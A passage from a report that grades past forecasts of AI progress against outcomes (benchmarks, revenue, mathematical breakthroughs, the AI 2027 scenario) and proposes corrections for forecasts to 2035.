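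The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Later forecasts of AI capabilities were also often too low. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who worked on the FrontierMath benchmark, describes a feeling when the benchmark launched in late 2024 that models' scores would stay below 5% for years. Within months they were between 10% and 25%.

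In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews the forecasts he made as a member of the LEAP panel. He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

Todd blames two mistakes. He often forecast a point halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, but the faster one continued. He also thought of progress in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

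Forecasters can avoid the second mistake by extrapolating the odds of solving a problem instead of the score. At 2% the odds are 1 to 49, and at 40% they are 2 to 3, about 33 times higher. If the odds kept growing 33-fold a year, a score of 40% at the end of 2025 would become 90% nine months later, close to the actual 94%. But the forecast depends heavily on the starting score. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% in December 2024, soon after the 2% result, and replacing the 2% with 24% lowers the forecast to 54%.

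A small test can make a forecast look worse than it was. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

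The panel's forecasts of time horizons were also too low. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had nearly reached the 80% horizon that experts forecast for the end of 2026. It had passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours and was close to the superforecasters' 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd had predicted six hours, which he considers on track. The median expert expected a model to reach eight hours in 2030. Getting there from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours takes 1.4 doublings, or five months at METR's November pace, so models may have done it already.

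Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts by 421 people. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
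| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. But the o3 results came out while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), the median FrontierMath forecast from people who answered before then was lower than the score o3 achieved that same month. Much of the final median's accuracy therefore came from new information.

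### Mathematical discovery

Forecasters erred most about open problems. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on September 8, 2026, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, which he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof by computer within a day. A result of this kind took 21 months, while the median researcher had expected it to take 30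 years.

Other forecasters also expected a longer wait, though their estimates varied widely. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and coming up with new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

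A forecaster who predicted all this could still be marked wrong because of a question's exact terms. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median prediction from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude toward a promising approach before it got ahead of him, so his proof might not qualify. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award him the prize, because the rules date from what the institute's president calls a "pre-AI era".

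It is harder to judge how much this error should change other forecasts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year in five kinds of task. For each, she made an easier prediction she thought about 80% likely and a harder one she thought about 20% likely. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had progressed much faster in mathematics than she forecast. AI systems had solved every problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, and their new proofs arguably met her harder test, a paper fit for a top journal. AI had also finished two Pokémon games. It was unclear whether an AI could organize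 a child's birthday party, and AI was far from being able to organize a 100-guest wedding.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities still look fairly good. They implied about five successes in ten by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), and AI had achieved roughly four by mid-August, if the mathematics paper and a simple visual novel count. She also says she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favors AI.

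### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it contains many dated predictions. Its writers published it in April 2025 and have graded it twice. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so 13 months of predicted change took 20. SWE-bench Verified scores had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, including that agents would be impressive but unreliable.

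The graders got the 65% figure by averaging within each category first, because seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from the graders no longer counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, when progress on SWE-bench had been slow. They considered their biggest error to be about public attention to AI. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which hadn't happened.

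Time horizons may lower the average again. In February they matched a typical path at the scenario's speed, but that path accelerates sharply and reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) at the end of 2026. Todd forecasts six hours, a twentieth of that, which would be about 16 months behind at METR's November pace.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which is independent of the project, reached a similar verdict. By April 2026, it had classified 53 of the scenario's predictions. Of the 44 that were testable by then, it rated 27 (61%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Capabilities mostly arrived later than predicted, while security developments arrived earlier. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's AI did.

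Observer (2026) praises the scenario's prediction that agents would succeed unevenly, but argues that economic disruption began earlier than predicted, among entry-level workers. Its evidence includes a 5.7% unemployment rate for recent American graduates in late 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. That gap could have many causes besides AI.

Slower progress than *AI 2027* described doesn't make it a bad forecast. As Todd points out, the scenario showed what its writers considered the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later. It also underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when the actual figure was about $65 billion.

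Reviewers of the same forecast don't always agree on which predictions failed. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027 and AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* (March 2026) called revenue his clearest miss, because the best figure at the time was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, so the verdict depends partly on whether the forecast was for one company or several. A later review, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), instead singled out as a miss his prediction that open-source models would fade.

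### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, since the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. But these employment figures settle only his claim about the need for radiologists, not his claim about how well AI would read scans.

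OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 also gets a low mark in the ledger. Whether it deserves one depends on what joining the workforce means. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's coding agent was already earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, so people were using it for work, but few firms could treat an agent as a member of staff.

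By September 2026, five of the ledger's 11 forecasts had been settled, and only one had come true, that of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The ledger is deliberately limited to the "loudest" predictions, so its 80% failure rate doesn't apply to AI forecasts in general. If 100 people guess when a technology will arrive, journalists will quote the earliest date, which will nearly always be too early even if the guesses are right on average.

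A complete record of predictions gives a better estimate of accuracy than a partial one. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades all of them a year later. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Many of the misses came true after the deadline. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022. However, the same people choose the predictions and grade them.

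### Do forecasters overestimate deployment?

A common view, which Epoch AI quotes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is that AI becomes impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as skeptics expect. If that were right, forecasters should lower their forecasts of AI use in 2035 and raise their forecasts of test scores.

The record supports the first half of this view better than the second. In the 2025 survey, unusually optimistic forecasters predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies later earned. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a better one would still have produced a forecast of about $19 billion at most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Most of the forecasters Todd reviews expected AI to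 assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

Todd says that most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by now. The State of AI Report's predictions were slightly more accurate on products and adoption (75% of 10 predictions) than on research (63% of 16), counting partial hits as half. With so few predictions, that difference could easily be chance.

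The evidence that forecasters overestimate deployment comes mainly from the predictions of famous people, who expected AI to replace workers sooner than it did. Ordinary forecasting panels underestimated AI sales and use. Outside the benchmark questions, the 2025 survey's main overestimate was of public concern about AI. This pattern fits the earlier evidence that individuals adopt AI faster than organizations do.

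### Why two years is a weak guide to nine

Nearly all the recent underestimates come from the period since late 2024, when progress sped up. Scores on FrontierMath and coding tests rose along with time horizons, largely for the same reasons, so the dozens of forecasts that missed this acceleration are closer to one observation than to dozens of independent ones.

It also matters whether forecasters misjudged the rate of growth or missed a single jump, because the two errors can look the same after one year but differ greatly later. Suppose someone expects AI's time horizon to double every seven months, and after a year it is 2.4 times as long as predicted. If the true doubling time is four months, the error compounds, and after nine years the horizon will be about 3,000 times as long as predicted. If AI instead made a single jump and then returned to the old trend, the horizon will still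 be 2.4 times as long as predicted.

Accuracy over a year or two doesn't show who is right about the long run, either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on risks by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 forecast that year's results about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI gives one reason. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward it, so high scores in 2025 couldn't prove him wrong.

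Better evidence will be available in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions have answers. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Corrections for a 2035 forecast

Forecasts for digital work with checkable results should be higher than the typical panel's. A modest correction is to double the odds, which turns a 50% chance into 67% and a 20% chance into 33%. Taken alone, the 2022 tournament would justify a larger correction, but its misses share a cause that may not last until 2035. The correction is still needed when forecasts are combined. Taking the median made the tournament's forecasts considerably more accurate because individual errors partly cancel out, but it can't remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

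Forecasts for 2035 should also keep fast and slow trends separate, rather than split the difference as Todd tends to do. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two trends are equally likely, and that AI would succeed at 90% of some set of jobs in 2035 on the fast trend and 30% on the slow one. The midpoint of 60% makes a success rate above 80% look unlikely, even though the forecaster's own assumptions give it a 50% chance. Keeping the trends separate is especially important because nobody knows whether AI's contribution to its own research will outweigh slower growth in compute.

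Forecasters should give separate dates for when AI can do a job, when many people pay for it to do the job, and when employers need fewer people. Hinton did not separate the first and last in his prediction. Past errors give little reason to predict a later date for widespread paid use, but some reason to predict a later date for employers needing fewer people. The slow growth of driverless taxi services is a reason to predict later dates for physical work too.

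Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, after one strong result, she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Her first forecast was closer to METR's November figure of 27 hours, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

For the same reason, forecasters shouldn't apply the correction for checkable work directly to AGI. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, but the clearest underestimates are in mathematics and code. This report's earlier estimate of a one-half to two-thirds chance that AI falls short of AGI is already well below the 86% that the panel's answers imply. Lowering it again because of these underestimates would partly count the same evidence twice.

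The last correction can only be made once part of the forecast period has passed. Daniel Kokotajlo's method with *AI 2027* is to write down a detailed path, later compare it with events, and adjust the rest for the difference in speed. Someone who did this at the end of 2030 and found progress running at 75% of the expected pace would predict that AI at the end of 2035 will be roughly where the original path had it in autumn 2033. The adjustment assumes the pace stays the same for another five years, so it would need repeating every year or so.
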